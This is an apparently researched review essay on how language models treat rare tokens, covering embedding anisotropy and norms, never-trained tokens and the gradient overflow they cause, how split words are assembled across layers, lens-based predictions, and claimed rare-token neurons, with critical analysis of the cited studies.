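Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, offer a geometric explanation. They picture a token's vectors as points on a gently curved surface. Moving a small distance t along the surface from a central point leads away from the tangent plane (the flat plane touching the surface at that point) by an amount proportional only to t². A weight matrix's gradient contains the input as a factor, so training updates the matrix mostly along the tangent directions. Later inputs then vary more in those directions, and the effect may reinforce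 itself.

To test this, Bernas and colleagues identified the main directions in which hidden states varied early in training in ten models. The squared gradient per dimension was often ten or more times as large in these directions as in an equal number of others, though the difference was usually smaller late in training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the input is a factor in the gradient. We would therefore expect large gradients wherever the inputs vary most, whether or not those gradients cause anisotropy.

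Most of these explanations can be true together, since they concern different parts of the model. The pushes on rare tokens and Adam's failure to cancel them out are linked causes that affect the output vectors, while the attention and tangent explanations concern the layers in between. An experiment in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* suggests that anisotropy in the hidden states has more than one cause. Moving some of the target probability to other tokens reduced the average cosine similarity between hidden states from 0.51 to between 0.31 and 0.40, so the training targets contribute to the anisotropy, but much of it remained after they were changed.

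At least one case fits none of these explanations well. In *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) tracked the input embedding table of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with untied tables. After 40,000 steps, the average vector of tokens missing from a text sample pointed slightly away from the table's frequency-weighted mean, with a cosine of −0.24. By 300,000 steps, the vectors of rare tokens had a cosine of 0.49 with that mean. Nakatsuka and Kubo do not determine the cause, and an untied input table does not receive the pushes that wrong answers get.

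### Are common tokens' vectors longer or shorter?

Researchers disagree about the length of rare tokens' embeddings as well as their direction. Bernas and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that common tokens have much shorter embeddings than rare ones. Jaiswal and colleagues found the reverse in a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, where the average length rose steadily from the rarest of their ten frequency groups to the most common.

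Part of the earlier work is about a different kind of model. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, mainly studied skip-gram, an older method that learns one vector per word by predicting the words around it. They found that a vector's squared length reflects how much the word tells us about its neighbors:

|w|² ~ Σ p(c | w) log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

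Here p(c) is how often word c occurs overall and p(c | w) is how often it occurs near w. Almost any word can occur near "of", so the two distributions are similar and the sum is small. "Teotihuacan" occurs near a much narrower set of words, so its sum is large. Common words therefore often have short vectors, but the relationship between the sum and vector length held even after Oyama and colleagues removed correlations due to frequency alone. Vector length thus reflects how informative a word is, and two equally common words can have vectors of different lengths.

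In transformers, the input and output embedding tables behave differently. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied input table, nearly all the embeddings still had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their initial values. In the untied output table and the tied table, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens. Both claims about length can therefore be right for the same table, over different ranges of frequency.

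After the best linear alignment, the tied vectors were also more similar to the untied output vectors (average cosine 0.72) than to the untied input vectors (0.53). Lopardo and colleagues traced this to early training, when gradients from the output side are much larger. When they scaled up the gradients from the input side, the tied vectors resembled the output vectors less. This suggests that a rare token's input vector in a tied model is shaped largely by the many times the token was not the correct next token.

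For an input table, weight decay and the number of updates explain much of the pattern. If the updates to a weight are mostly noise, each one adds about η² to the weight's mean square σ², where η is the learning rate. Weight decay with strength λ removes about 2ηλσ². The two balance when

σ = √(η / 2λ)

A weight that gets few updates settles below this balance. In simulations by Nakatsuka and Kubo, a weight with a gradient in 10% of steps settled at 0.86 of the balance, and one with a gradient in 1% of steps settled at 0.50. In small networks they trained with weight decay on the input table, the vectors of common tokens were at 0.96 to 0.99 of the balance, those of moderately frequent tokens at 0.69, and those of rare tokens at 0.36. Tokens that never occurred shrank towards zero. Larger batches should bring rare tokens closer to the balance, because each batch is more likely to contain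 them.

Without weight decay on the embedding table, embeddings can keep growing. OLMo 2 exempts its input embedding table from weight decay, and in the 1B model the typical size of a single value in the table rose from 0.020 at the start to 0.153 after 300,000 steps. With 2,048 dimensions, this means the typical embedding's length grew from about 0.9 to 6.9. Based on the same simulations, the embeddings of common tokens should still grow faster than those of rare tokens, but rare tokens' embeddings should stay near their initial length instead of shrinking.

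| Source | Vectors | Length as frequency rises |
|---|---|---|
| Lopardo and colleagues | Untied input table, early in training | Nearly constant |
| Lopardo and colleagues | Untied output table and tied table, early in training | Rises, then falls |
| Nakatsuka and Kubo | Untied input table with weight decay | Rises |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Embedding table, weight decay of 0.1 | Rises |

We would expect the increase in vector length that Jaiswal and colleagues found for an input table with weight decay. Their averages could also hide a fall in length among the most common tokens. Their most common group contains 6,554 tokens, with counts from 1,856 to about a million, so a few hundred very common tokens would have little effect on its average. In current language models, common tokens do not always have shorter vectors than rare ones, although the most common tokens may have shorter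 vectors in output and tied tables.

Bernas and colleagues also report correlations between a token's frequency and how much its vector moved during training, which are easy to misread as evidence about the vector's length. For each token, they averaged the vector over many training checkpoints and measured how far the vector at each checkpoint was from that average. The correlation between this distance and the logarithm of the token's frequency was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, so common tokens moved less. It was about −0.2 in the smaller EuroBERT model and 0.1 in the larger one. The researchers suggest that EuroBERT differs because it predicts masked words and its training data balance languages more evenly. The measure combines random movement with steady change, so a rare token whose vector slowly shrank would also appear unstable.

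### Tokens that training never reached

In the extreme case, a token is in the vocabulary but never occurs in the training data. This can happen because developers often build the tokenizer separately from the final training corpus, or reserve entries for later use. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) introduced a way to detect such under-trained tokens automatically. Their method includes a round-trip test, which converts a token's number into text and runs the tokenizer on that text. If the same number doesn't come back, ordinary text probably can't produce the token, so it matters less that the model never learned it.

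In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 291 open models. They looked for input vectors shorter than 10⁻⁶ (ordinary ones have lengths near 1) and tested each token alone and in eight short phrases. They found near-zero tokens that text can produce in 67 models, all of them among the 190 untied models rather than the 101 tied ones. The tokens included Telugu and Basque word pieces in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1, so ordinary text in those languages can contain them.

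Weight decay explains both the tiny lengths and the difference between tied and untied models. An input vector that never gets a gradient shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step. Under the published training schedule for OLMoE, an open model, such a vector would shrink by a total factor of e⁻²⁶ to e⁻²⁷, from a length of 1 to about 2 to 5 × 10⁻¹². Of the model's 251 near-zero vectors, 250 had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. That sample is far too small to prove that they were absent from the full 5.1 trillion, but the close match with uninterrupted decay is strong evidence that their vectors never got a gradient.

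The output vectors of these tokens mostly have ordinary lengths, because training applies a gradient to the output vector of every wrong answer. Among 979 near-zero tokens that Liu and colleagues sampled, 92% had an output vector at least 0.3 times as long as the model's median. In a tied model, these gradients keep the shared vector at a normal length, so a search for short vectors will miss tokens that never appeared in the model's training data. The vector of a token that occurred a few times may also be too long to count as near-zero, so the 67 models are only those with the most extreme cases.

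A transformer can usually cope with a near-zero vector during training, because attention adds information from earlier tokens in the first layer, although the model still can't distinguish one near-zero token from another. But in some newer designs that replace attention with gated recurrence, such as Mamba, a near-zero input can also shut off most of the information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state stays tiny over several layers. Each layer's rescaling step then multiplies the gradient by up to 1,000, and the gradient for that embedding can grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

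To keep training stable, standard software squares the gradients to compute their total length, then scales them down if that length is too large. The square of a gradient above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ exceeds the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold, so the total becomes infinite. Dividing by infinity then turns every gradient in the batch into zero, without an error message. When Liu and colleagues continued training a Nemotron model on Telugu text, about 20% of the steps lost their updates this way. Scaling the embedding gradients separately fixed the problem.

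Another option is to compute embeddings from spelling, so that no token depends entirely on its own updates. In Shravan's design, a fixed code represents the bytes in a token and their positions, and one learned matrix turns this code into an embedding. Every token in a batch helps train the matrix, so even an unseen token gets a vector related to those of similarly spelled words. Over three pairs of runs with 124-million-parameter models, the loss averaged 3.295 nats with this design and 3.378 with a standard tied table, which is shared between input and output. But the new design also had a separate output table, so the embeddings may not account for the whole difference.

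### How frequency distorts similarity

People often use cosine similarity to judge whether two words have related meanings. A shared offset makes this unreliable, especially if it is a larger part of some vectors than of others. For example, two related common tokens might have the same offset of length 2 and independent parts of length 1, with a cosine of 0.5 between those parts. Their overall cosine is (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.90. If two unrelated rare tokens have the same offset but independent parts of length 0.5, their cosine is 4/4.25 = 0.94, so the unrelated pair looks more similar. Subtracting the offset gives cosines of 0.5 for the related pair and 0 for the unrelated pair, which is the right order.

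This example only shows how such a distortion could arise. Bernas and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that found frequency does distort similarities between the vectors of words in context. Anyone who compares rare and common words by cosine should therefore check whether frequency explains the result.

Subtracting the mean is a common remedy, but there is more than one mean to choose from. An ordinary average counts every vocabulary entry equally, so it mostly describes rare tokens. Frequency-weighted whitening, which Yokoi and colleagues proposed in 2024, counts each token in proportion to its frequency f(k):

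μ = Σ f(k) w(k)

C = Σ f(k) (w(k) − μ)(w(k) − μ)ᵀ

w′(k) = C^(−1/2) (w(k) − μ)

The method subtracts the weighted mean μ, then uses the weighted covariance C to rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This holds when each token counts as often as it occurs in text, but not necessarily when each vocabulary entry counts once. The choice of weights can make a large difference. In OLMo 2 1B after 40,000 steps, the average vector of tokens missing from the text sample pointed partly away from the weighted mean, so subtracting the weighted mean would not remove the average of the missing tokens.

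After such corrections, embeddings show some structure. Shravan subtracted the ordinary mean and looked up the five nearest neighbors of words such as "run" and "nation" in the six models. About two thirds of these neighbors were the same word with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation.

Rare tokens can also sit near tokens with related meanings or uses. Jaiswal and colleagues give two examples from the main embedding table of a TIDE model. The nearest neighbors of "asynchronously" included "asynchronous", "sequentially" and "concurrently", but also "horizontally" and "seamlessly", which share little with it except being adverbs. The neighbors of "fred" were other first names. Two examples can't establish a general pattern, but they show that rare tokens don't always cluster together regardless of meaning.

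### Does reducing anisotropy help rare tokens?

The syntactic smoothing experiments are one of the more direct tests because they measured both anisotropy and the bias towards common tokens in the same small models. The table below gives this bias as the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between grammar questions that favor common tokens and those that favor rare ones. It also gives overall accuracy on the grammar test and on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

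| Training method | Bias | Average cosine | Grammar | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.8 | 0.51 | 71.4 | 69.6 |
| Uniform smoothing, α = 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.34 | 72.1 | 67.2 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α falling from 0.8 to 0 | 5.2 | 0.31 | 72.2 | 67.7 |

Uniform smoothing spreads the share α of the target probability equally over all the other tokens, regardless of grammar. Every version of smoothing reduced both the bias and the anisotropy, but the models with less anisotropy did not always have less bias. The model with the lowest average cosine had a larger bias than the one with uniform smoothing, whose average cosine was much higher. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* reports a correlation of 0.73 between the two measures, but this includes several checkpoints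 from each training run, which are not independent. Smoothing may affect bias and anisotropy separately, in which case reducing anisotropy in some other way need not help rare tokens.

The benefits for ordinary tasks are also uncertain. All the smoothed models did slightly better than the standard one on the grammar test, but the two syntactic versions in the table lost about two points on MNLI. Lopardo and colleagues cite several studies, including *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, as evidence that more evenly spread vectors improve performance. Bernas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rudman and Eickhoff in which keeping or increasing anisotropy often worked better. They also cite work showing that several common measures of anisotropy are unreliable.

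Removing the direction that all token embeddings share can greatly increase a trained model's loss. Nakatsuka and Kubo subtracted the mean vector from the input table of OLMo 2 1B at different stages of training. The loss rose by only 0.02 nats at 40,000 steps, but by 0.72 at 100,000 and 1.75 at 300,000. In another experiment, they reassigned the old vectors to random tokens and trained the embeddings from there for 300 steps with the other layers frozen. For the 300,000-step model, the final loss was 0.12 nats higher when they subtracted the mean from the starting vectors. The later layers apparently came to rely on the shared direction.

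## What happens to a rare word as it passes through the layers?

Many rare words have no embedding of their own because the tokenizer splits them into pieces. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In its early layers, a model usually combines such pieces into a representation of the whole word, stored in the hidden state of the last piece. The effect of rarity on the later layers is less clear, partly because two common methods of reading a model's middle layers give opposite results.

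### Assembling the pieces

The last piece of a split word is the natural place for the model to represent the whole word, because attention in these models can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Researchers call this merging of pieces detokenization, a term that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, according to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025).

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word. They first took words from Wikipedia that have their own token and split them artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the last piece's hidden state matched the original word's embedding better than any other. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no such embedding, so for these they inserted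 the last piece's hidden state in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and checked whether the model wrote out the word.

| Input | Success at the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, artificially split | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typo | about 40% | 66% |
| Word that the tokenizer splits | 64% | 77.4% |

The model was not trained with these hidden states as inputs, so if it repeats the word correctly, that is strong evidence that the state represents the whole word. A failure is weaker evidence that the state doesn't, because the model may have assembled the word in a form that doesn't work as an input.

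Much of this processing happens in the feed-forward blocks. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The success rate fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect. When they split country names and asked the model for the capitals, accuracy fell from 88% to 41% after the targeted removals, compared with 74% after random ones.

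Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and the feed-forward blocks by comparing pairs of split words that share a piece. Llama 2 7B assembles "po" + "or" well but "err" + "or" badly. Copying one attention output from the first run into the second, at layer 1 (counting from zero), moved the final representation 53% of the way towards "poor". They then compared "fo" + "lder", which the model assembles well, with "fo" + "od", which it assembles badly. These share their first piece, and copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to carry information about the earlier piece, which the feed-forward block combines with the last one. Closing 80% of the gap took the layers up to layer 2 for two-piece words and up to layer 6 for six-piece words. The same division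 between attention and the feed-forward blocks appeared in all twelve models they tested.

Once a model has assembled a word, the original pieces become harder to detect. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current and neighboring tokens from a hidden state. In the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens dropped sharply at the last piece of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", the model may overwrite both tokens as it forms a representation of the films.

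Feucht and colleagues also used this erasure to list the multi-token expressions that a model treats as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the list contained less than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. So although erasure is clear on average, it is a poor test of whether a model has assembled a particular word.

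### Do rarer words fail more often?

The 22.6% of words that Llama 2 7B never repeated correctly may have been the rarest ones, and Kaplan and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this from another experiment. In it, a simple classifier used hidden states to tell 10,000 real words from shuffled pieces. It reached 89% accuracy at layer 13, and the real words it misclassified as gibberish were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". This analysis of the classifier's errors did not include success rates for words of different frequencies.

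The other two studies can't settle the question, because Feucht and colleagues tested names the model knew, and Busigin and Pinter needed a single-token version of each word for comparison, which excludes most rare words and technical terms.

Their results do include an example of failure, though. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicts continuations such as "technology", just as it does after the ordinary token "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. The tokenizer would normally produce neither split, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. For the fifth of splits that the model assembled best, its top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth.

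Busigin and Pinter could also predict these failures from layer 2. Given one split from the best fifth and one from the worst, their probe ranked the two correctly 94% of the time for words on their own and 97% for words in sentences. The probe would be less accurate in practice, because they left out the middle 60% of cases, which are the hardest to classify.

### Change and influence

Rare tokens also seem to interact differently with the rest of the sentence. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained small six-layer transformers to translate, predict the next token or fill in masked tokens. They measured how much the hidden states of a group of tokens changed from one layer to the next, ignoring changes that a single linear transformation could explain.

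In the translation and next-token models, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones in every layer, although the difference shrank towards the top of the next-token model. This may be partly because common words such as prepositions depend more on context. Prepositions and conjunctions also changed more than other parts of speech, so the effects of frequency and grammar are hard to separate. In the model that filled in hidden tokens, rare tokens changed more near the top, where the model has to recover the token's identity.

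Voita and colleagues measured a token's influence by stopping the other positions from attending to it at one layer and recording how much the hidden states at those positions changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. This difference was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in all layers of the next-token model. An earlier study by Voita and other colleagues had found a likely mechanism in translation models, an attention head in the first layer that tends to point to the least frequent token in each sentence. They found such a head for every language pair they considered.

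Voita and colleagues suspect that the head results from overfitting, because the extreme influence disappeared when they replaced 10% of the input tokens with random ones during training. But the replacement could also have trained the model to ignore rare tokens, whether or not it had been overfitting before. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and uniform replacement, each token would appear by mistake about three times per million positions. If a token normally occurs once per million, more than three quarters of its appearances would then be mistakes.

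These models are tiny by current standards, so the patterns may not carry over to large decoder models (those that predict the next token, such as Llama). The closest evidence in Kaplan and colleagues' study is that in Llama 2 7B, the second piece of a two-piece word attends strongly to the first in layers 1 and 2, then up to 90% less in later layers. They did not compare tokens by frequency, so this finding neither confirms nor contradicts the 2019 results.

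### Early guesses

So far the rare word has been an input, but a model must also predict rare words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied which token four models would predict if they stopped at each layer. The simplest way to find out is the logit lens, which multiplies a middle layer's hidden state by the unembedding, as if it came from the last layer. But middle layers may arrange information differently, so Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens. This first applies a matrix A and an offset b, learned separately for each layer to match the model's final predictions:

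p = softmax(U · norm(A h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, U is the unembedding and norm is the model's final rescaling step.

The ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of Pythia 6.9B's top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of its final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up about 10% of early predictions, and their share roughly quadrupled by the last layer. Later layers changed about 80% of the first layer's predictions when the predicted token was among the ten most common, and nearly all of them when it was outside the top 1,000.

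More predictable words also became the top prediction at earlier layers. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token answer to a factual question, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. The first token of a multi-token name is therefore the hardest to predict.

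The logit lens gives the opposite result for the early layers, where most of its top predictions are tokens outside the 1,000 most common. Both results could arise if an early hidden state contains little information about the next token. The logit lens would then produce a more or less arbitrary token, which would usually be outside the top 1,000 because nearly all of the vocabulary is. The tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final predictions, would do best by choosing a very common token. If so, the early "guess" would reflect the tuned lens's training at least as much as the model's own processing.

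Gupta and colleagues checked for such bias in two ways. First, they found that the average probability the tuned lens gave each token matched the model's final average. This is weak evidence against bias, because the lens's training rewards that match. Second, they cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. This is stronger evidence, although the lens could still have learned to favor "the" from similar words such as "a".

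The choice of lens may also affect estimates of when a model settles on a prediction. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the logit lens to six newer open models. In five of them, the top prediction for over half of the tokens became final only in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. These figures may be too high, because the logit lens can miss a prediction that earlier layers represent in another form. Llama's lower figure may partly reflect repetitive output, which makes the next token easy to predict. One of its runs contained only 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048.

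### Contextual collapse

If two words fit equally well into the same sentence, their hidden states may become very similar, which Jaiswal and colleagues call contextual collapse. They placed pairs of tokens in identical sentence templates and measured the distance between each pair's hidden states in a standard model with 1 billion parameters. The pairs included "their" and "there", years such as 1847 and 1849, and the painkillers ibuprofen and acetaminophen. The distances were close to zero in most layers and grew only in the last few, where the years still remained close. Contextual collapse is not limited to rare tokens, since "their" and "there" are both very common.

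They argue that collapse limits what a feed-forward block F can do. Suppose that the hidden states h(u) and h(v) of two tokens are at most δ apart, and that the ideal outputs g(u) and g(v) are a distance C apart. Let L be the block's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Then

max(|F(h(u)) − g(u)|, |F(h(v)) − g(v)|) ≥ (C − Lδ) / 2

The two actual outputs can be at most Lδ apart. If the ideal outputs are further apart than that, the errors on the two tokens must add up to at least C − Lδ, so the larger error is at least half of that. For example, if δ = 0.1, L = 5 and C = 2, the actual outputs are at most 0.5 apart, so the larger error is at least 0.75.

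The inequality is correct, but it only matters if C is larger than Lδ, and a small δ alone doesn't guarantee that. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that training keeps L small, because a large L would amplify every small change in the input and make training unstable. But L only measures how much the block stretches distances in its most sensitive direction, so a block could be very sensitive to the difference between "their" and "there" and much less sensitive to other changes.

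### Do small distances matter?

The model also rescales each hidden state before the feed-forward block, so the block never receives the raw states whose distances Jaiswal and colleagues measured. The rescaling step, RMSNorm, divides a state by the root mean square of its values. Leaving aside some learned weights, every state then has length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For two states that both have length r, the distance after rescaling is

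δ′ = √d · δ / r

With 2,048 dimensions, √d is about 45. If two states have length 1 and are 0.1 apart, they are about 4.5 apart after rescaling. With L = 5, the outputs could then be up to 23 apart, and the inequality would no longer rule out the ideal outputs in the example. If the states have length 100, the same raw distance becomes 0.045 after rescaling, and the larger error must be at least 0.89. Raw distances are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lengths of the states. If the states are short in early layers and grow as each layer adds to them, unrelated tokens could look close together early on and far apart at the end. A fairer test would divide each distance by the length of the states and compare the result with that for unrelated words.

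Jaiswal and colleagues also write that later layers can't recover the distinction between two tokens once the middle layers erase it, but their own measurements suggest that the middle layers don't fully erase it. The two sentences are identical up to the token in question, and attention can't use later tokens, so the later layers receive the same information from earlier positions in both sentences. If the hidden states move apart in the last layers, the difference must come from the small gap that remained in the middle layers.

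In their TIDE model, which adds token-specific vectors at every layer, the states of the paired tokens were farther apart, mainly from the middle layers onwards. We would expect adding different vectors to two states to separate them, so the larger distances don't show that the small ones were causing errors. Linear probes like those of Feucht and colleagues could test this more directly, by checking whether the middle layers still contain enough information to tell 1847 from 1849.

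## Are there neurons devoted to rare tokens?

Some neurons raise or lower the scores of rare tokens as a group, but the evidence that any of them work only for rare tokens is weak. Three papers from 2025 report a small set of neurons in the last layer with an unusually strong effect on rare tokens. But some of these neurons may adjust predictions for frequency across the whole vocabulary. A separate debate in late 2026 about whether people can understand individual neurons relies largely on averages over text, in which rare inputs count for little.

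### Adjusting predictions for frequency

A model can make common tokens more likely in every context without using any neurons. In GPT-2, the last rescaling step before the unembedding, called LayerNorm, also adds a learned vector b to the rescaled hidden state n. The score of token k is then

z(k) = w(k) · (n + b) = w(k) · n + w(k) · b

Only the first term depends on the context. The second is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, so if it is larger for common tokens, it shifts every prediction towards them. Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) found that biases in the last stage of BERT and GPT-2 help these models match the frequencies of words in ordinary text. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which has no bias vector, so any adjustment for frequency must happen elsewhere.

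One place is the last feed-forward block. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified what they call token frequency neurons, which change each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency f(k). If a neuron adds c log f(k) to every score, the new probabilities are

p′(k) ∝ p(k) f(k)^c

A positive c favors common tokens and a negative c favors rare ones. If "the" is a million times as frequent as "Teotihuacan", then c = −0.1 multiplies the odds of "Teotihuacan" relative to "the" by 10^0.6, or about 4, in every context where the neuron has this effect.

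To find such neurons in Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated this while holding constant the part of the scores along the log-frequency direction. If the loss now changed much less, the neuron had been affecting it mainly through frequency. They also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

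One of these neurons, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, moves the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies in the training data when it is more active. Surprisingly, it does this by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron makes the model less confident, which slightly worsens its predictions when its top choice is right and can improve them when it is wrong.

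Entropy neurons, which the same paper covers, reduce confidence in a different way. They make the hidden state longer in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. The rescaling step then shrinks the rest of the state, so the scores move closer together and unlikely tokens gain probability. Both types of neuron can change the loss on rare words, although neither represents a particular rare word.

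### The search for rare-token neurons

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, adapted this method to look for neurons that matter especially for rare tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, they examined only the last feed-forward block, whose output goes almost directly to the unembedding. Their data were 25,088 tokens from C4, a corpus of web pages, filtered to keep rare tokens.

For each neuron i, they replaced its activation n(i) with its average n̄(i). If w(i) is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state h, the altered state is

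h̃ = h + (n̄(i) − n(i)) w(i)

This procedure, called mean ablation, keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only its variation from one context to another. The neuron's influence is the average absolute change in loss:

Δloss(i) = average of |L(h) − L(h̃)|

Influence is based on the absolute change in loss, so a neuron can have a large influence without being useful. A neuron that lowers the loss on half of the tokens and raises it equally on the other half scores as high as one that lowers it by the same amount on all of them. Liu and colleagues therefore also distinguished neurons that boost rare tokens from neurons that suppress them.

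They ranked the neurons by influence and plotted influence against rank, with both axes on a log scale. A power law, in which influence is proportional to 1/rank^κ, is a straight line on such a plot. About 11% of the neurons followed a line. The weakest 87.4% fell below it, and the strongest 1.7%, called rare-token neurons or plateau neurons, lay above it. "Plateau" is a slightly misleading name, because their influence still falls with rank, though it stays clearly above the line. Their distance above the line was close to zero early in training and grew later, so the models learn this pattern.

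Two papers from September 2025 compared rare tokens with common ones. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found a plateau of about 1% of neurons for rare tokens, but no plateau for common tokens, in several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) reports the same contrast and a slope of κ = 1.84 for common tokens.

A few neurons dominate for common tokens too, even without a plateau. With κ = 1.84, the most influential neuron would account for about 55% of the summed influence, and the top 20 for about 95%. The claim about rare tokens is only that their top neurons are even more influential than the line predicts.

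The published figures also allow for some deviation among common tokens. Liu reports that 95% of the neurons lie within 0.1 of the fitted line on the log scale and that the line explains 94% of the variance. If both figures cover the whole layer, the remaining 5% must typically be off by a factor of six or more. In GPT-2 XL, whose last block has 6,400 neurons, that would be 320. They may all be weak neurons at the bottom of the ranking, but we can't determine that from these two figures.

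### A moving cut-off

The three papers don't use the same definition of a rare token.

| Paper | Rare tokens | Size of plateau |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* (May) | Below the 50th percentile of frequency, correctly spelled English words only | 1.7% of neurons |
| *Distributed Specialization* (September) | Below the 15th percentile, without the very rarest | About 1% of neurons |
| *No Clustering, No Routing* (September) | Below the 50th percentile (main text), or under 100 occurrences in a web corpus (appendix) | Top 15 to 20 neurons |

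The last block of Pythia 410M has 4,096 neurons, so 1.7% would be about 70 neurons and the top 15 to 20 would be under 0.5%. The size of the plateau therefore differs between the papers by a factor of three or more, although all describe a small group at the top.

Liu and colleagues count every token above the 15th percentile as common. Most vocabulary entries are fairly rare, so if the percentile refers to vocabulary entries, their "common" group contains many tokens that would count as rare in the other two papers. They report that the main patterns stayed the same at other percentiles, but they give no figures for this.

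They also removed the rarest tokens because these behaved inconsistently across the analyses. This may be a sensible way to remove noise, since some of these tokens are probably fragments that the model has hardly ever seen. But it means the results apply to moderately rare tokens, and it is still unclear whether the plateau neurons consistently affect the rarest ones.

The sample may also be too small. If the 25,088 tokens are ordinary running text and the percentiles refer to a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, then under Zipf's law the bottom half of the vocabulary would supply about 1,500 of the sampled tokens, and the bottom 15% only about 360, even before removing the very rarest. With such small samples, a few unusual contexts could push a neuron to the top of the ranking. Ranking the neurons on one set of rare tokens and measuring their influence on another would be a simple way to check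 this.

### Would a frequency neuron look the same?

Rare tokens usually have a higher loss to begin with, and this inflates the measure. If removing a neuron changes the score of the right answer by a small amount Δz and leaves the other scores alone, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ −(1 − p) Δz

where p is the probability of the right answer. With Δz = 0.1, the loss changes by 0.01 nats if p is 0.9 and by 0.1 nats if p is 0.001. The same neuron therefore appears ten times as influential on the token that the model predicts badly. If this affected all neurons equally, it would move the whole curve up on a log plot without changing its shape, so it can't explain the plateau by itself.

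Token frequency neurons could change the shape, because they affect rare tokens much more than common ones. If such a neuron adds c log f(k) to every score, the loss on the right answer y changes at the rate

dL/dc = Σ p(k) log f(k) − log f(y)

The first term is the average log frequency of the tokens the model is predicting. Suppose this average corresponds to a token that occurs once in 1,000. The rate is then about −1.2 if the right answer occurs once in 300 and 6.9 if it occurs once in a million, so a small change in c moves the loss on the rare token almost six times as much. A group of token frequency neurons would therefore stand out more in a ranking based on rare tokens than in one based on common tokens, even though it acts on the entire vocabulary.

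This explanation fits some of the other findings. There are tens of thousands of rare tokens and at most about a hundred plateau neurons, so these neurons can't each serve one token. They also include both boosting and suppressing neurons, as we would expect if they shift probability between common and rare tokens. The second measurement that Stolfo and colleagues used could test this explanation directly. If the plateau neurons lose most of their influence when the log-frequency direction is held constant, they are mainly frequency adjusters. Neither of the September papers reports this test, or how many plateau neurons also rank near the top for common tokens.

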